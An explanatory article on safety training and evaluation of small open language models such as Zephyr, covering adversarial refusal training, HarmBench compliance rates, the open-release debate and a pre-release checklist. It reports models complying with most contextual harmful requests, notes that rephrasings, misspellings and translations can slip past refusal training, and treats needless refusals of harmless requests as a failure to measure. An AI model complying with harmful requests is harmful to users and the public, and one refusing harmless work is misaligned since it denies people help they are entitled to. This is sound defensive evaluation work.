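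Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, comparing the same answer sources, and reported minimal differences on five academic tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages ranged only from 0.56 to 0.58. Scores on individual tests varied more. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, Mistral 7B scored 0.37 on MMLU, compared with 0.47 for the original UltraFeedback pairs, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Because these models trained on general prompts, the comparison doesn't show how much training on the safety pairs reduces helpfulness.

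### Adversarial training on Zephyr's code

Mazeika and colleagues took a more aggressive approach. They started from the Mistral 7B base model, used Zephyr's code, and trained against a pool of 180 hostile prompts that a program kept updating as the model changed. The loss had three parts:

L = −log(1 − p(t|x)) − log p(refusal|x) + L_SFT

Here x is a hostile prompt and t is the opening of a compliant answer. The first term is 2.3 if the model gives that opening a probability of 90%, and 0.1 if the probability is 10%. The second term rewards a fixed refusal, and the third is the ordinary SFT loss on UltraChat, which keeps the model useful.

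| | Zephyr | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Contextual requests | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 6.0 |

The model learned to refuse nearly all the standard requests but still complied with almost half of the contextual ones. It also improved less against hostile prompts that differed from those in its training data. Testing only standard requests would have missed these weaknesses.

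Mazeika and colleagues said their model preserved general performance, comparing its 6.0 on MT-Bench with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. That half-point difference is close to the smallest that can be established with MT-Bench. Their model scored 1.3 points below Zephyr, partly because it was trained without DPO. Zephyr's version with SFT alone scored 6.64, so the safety training may have lowered the score by around 0.6 points. MT-Bench also can't be used to detect refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious.

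Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, at least twice as much as a typical Zephyr experiment. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $256, so cost was not a strong reason to leave refusals out.

### What newer small models report

Hugging Face published SmolLM3's recipe in July 2025 in unusual detail, with test results for knowledge, math, code, languages and long inputs. The announcement names no safety dataset and includes no safety test results. Qwen3-32B wrote some of the training answers, so SmolLM3 may have inherited some refusals, as Vicuna did, but readers can't tell from the published scores.

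Other models had screened the instructions in the earlier SmolTalk dataset for safety. Screening keeps harmful material out of the training data, but it can also remove the examples that would teach a student model to refuse. A dataset containing only harmless requests and helpful answers lacks these examples, as do Zephyr's filtered dialogues.

Developers can report safety results even for models they haven't trained for safety. Microsoft did this for Orca 2, a pair of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the models' fine-tuning didn't explicitly consider safety, but the Orca 2 paper measured how readily they produced harmful and copyrighted text. In HarmBench, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 41.0% of standard requests. That is a poor result, but people choosing a model can take such numbers into account.

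### The dispute over release

*Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* (Interconnects, June 2023), published four months before Zephyr, observed that people discussed open models almost entirely in terms of helpfulness. The benchmarks of the time encouraged this, and Zephyr's filtering was a reasonable way to score well on them.

The best argument for releasing a model like Zephyr is that other people can then study and change it. Mazeika and colleagues built their defense on Zephyr's code and compared the resulting model with Zephyr. A model with few refusals is also a cleaner starting point for a team that wants to set its own limits, such as one building a tool to recognize scams. Hugging Face gave this kind of personalized alignment as its reason for the constitutional AI project. Withholding Zephyr would also not have kept its abilities from the public, because Mistral 7B was already available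 and anyone could fine-tune it for a few hundred dollars.

Defenders of open release are only partly right that search engines offer the same harmful information. In a small test, one of HarmBench's developers searched Google for the material sought by 20 requests from each of three datasets. The searches found it for half of the requests from AdvBench, an older dataset, but for none of HarmBench's contextual requests. Zephyr complied with 86% of the contextual requests. Its answers would not necessarily have worked, however, and nobody has measured how much a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 actually helps a criminal.

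Shipping such a model as an assistant can put its own users at risk, for example someone in distress who asks about self-harm, so the case against it doesn't depend on misuse by expert criminals. These users won't have read the model card, and developers who merge or fine-tune the model may not pass its warnings on, just as the makers of merged models lost track of contaminated ancestor models. Hugging Face's card included a clear warning, but it also described the model as one that "can be used for chat" and linked to a public demo.

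For a research release of model weights, a prominent warning and measured rates of compliance with harmful requests are a reasonable minimum. Zephyr's release had only the warning. A public assistant also needs refusal training, a separate filter on requests and replies, or both. Filters are the most common defense in commercial products, and a team can add one without retraining the model.

### A minimum set of checks before release

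A small team can run these checks in a few days.

| Check | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | HarmBench's standard and contextual requests | A separate compliance rate for each group |
| Other wordings and languages | Rephrased harmful requests in every language the model supports | The largest rise over the plain wording |
| Needless refusals | OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and its toxic ones, plus ordinary requests from the team's own users | Refusal rates for all three groups |
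| Truthfulness | Factual questions absent from the training data | Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, counted separately |
| The judge | At least 100 answers that people have labeled | How often the judge misses compliance or flags a refusal |

For the second check, *SORRY-Bench* (2024) provides about 8,800 variations on its harmful requests, including slang, misspellings, and translations into languages such as Tamil and French. A student model whose safety examples were all in polite English may not refuse harmful requests phrased in other ways.

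A model that complies with none of 200 harmful requests could still have a true compliance rate as high as 1.5%, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result. A service that receives thousands of harmful requests a month would then give dozens of harmful answers. The judge's mistakes also matter most when compliance is rare. If it wrongly flags 2% of refusals as compliance, a model that complies 1% of the time will appear to comply about 3% of the time. When only a few answers are flagged, someone should read them all.

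The team should run the checks on the SFT model as well as the final one, because DPO can change how often a model refuses. The final run should use the exact version that people will download, after any merging or compression, with the chat template and system message they will use. If the compliance rate is too high and the team adds more refusal examples, it also has to repeat the test for needless refusals.
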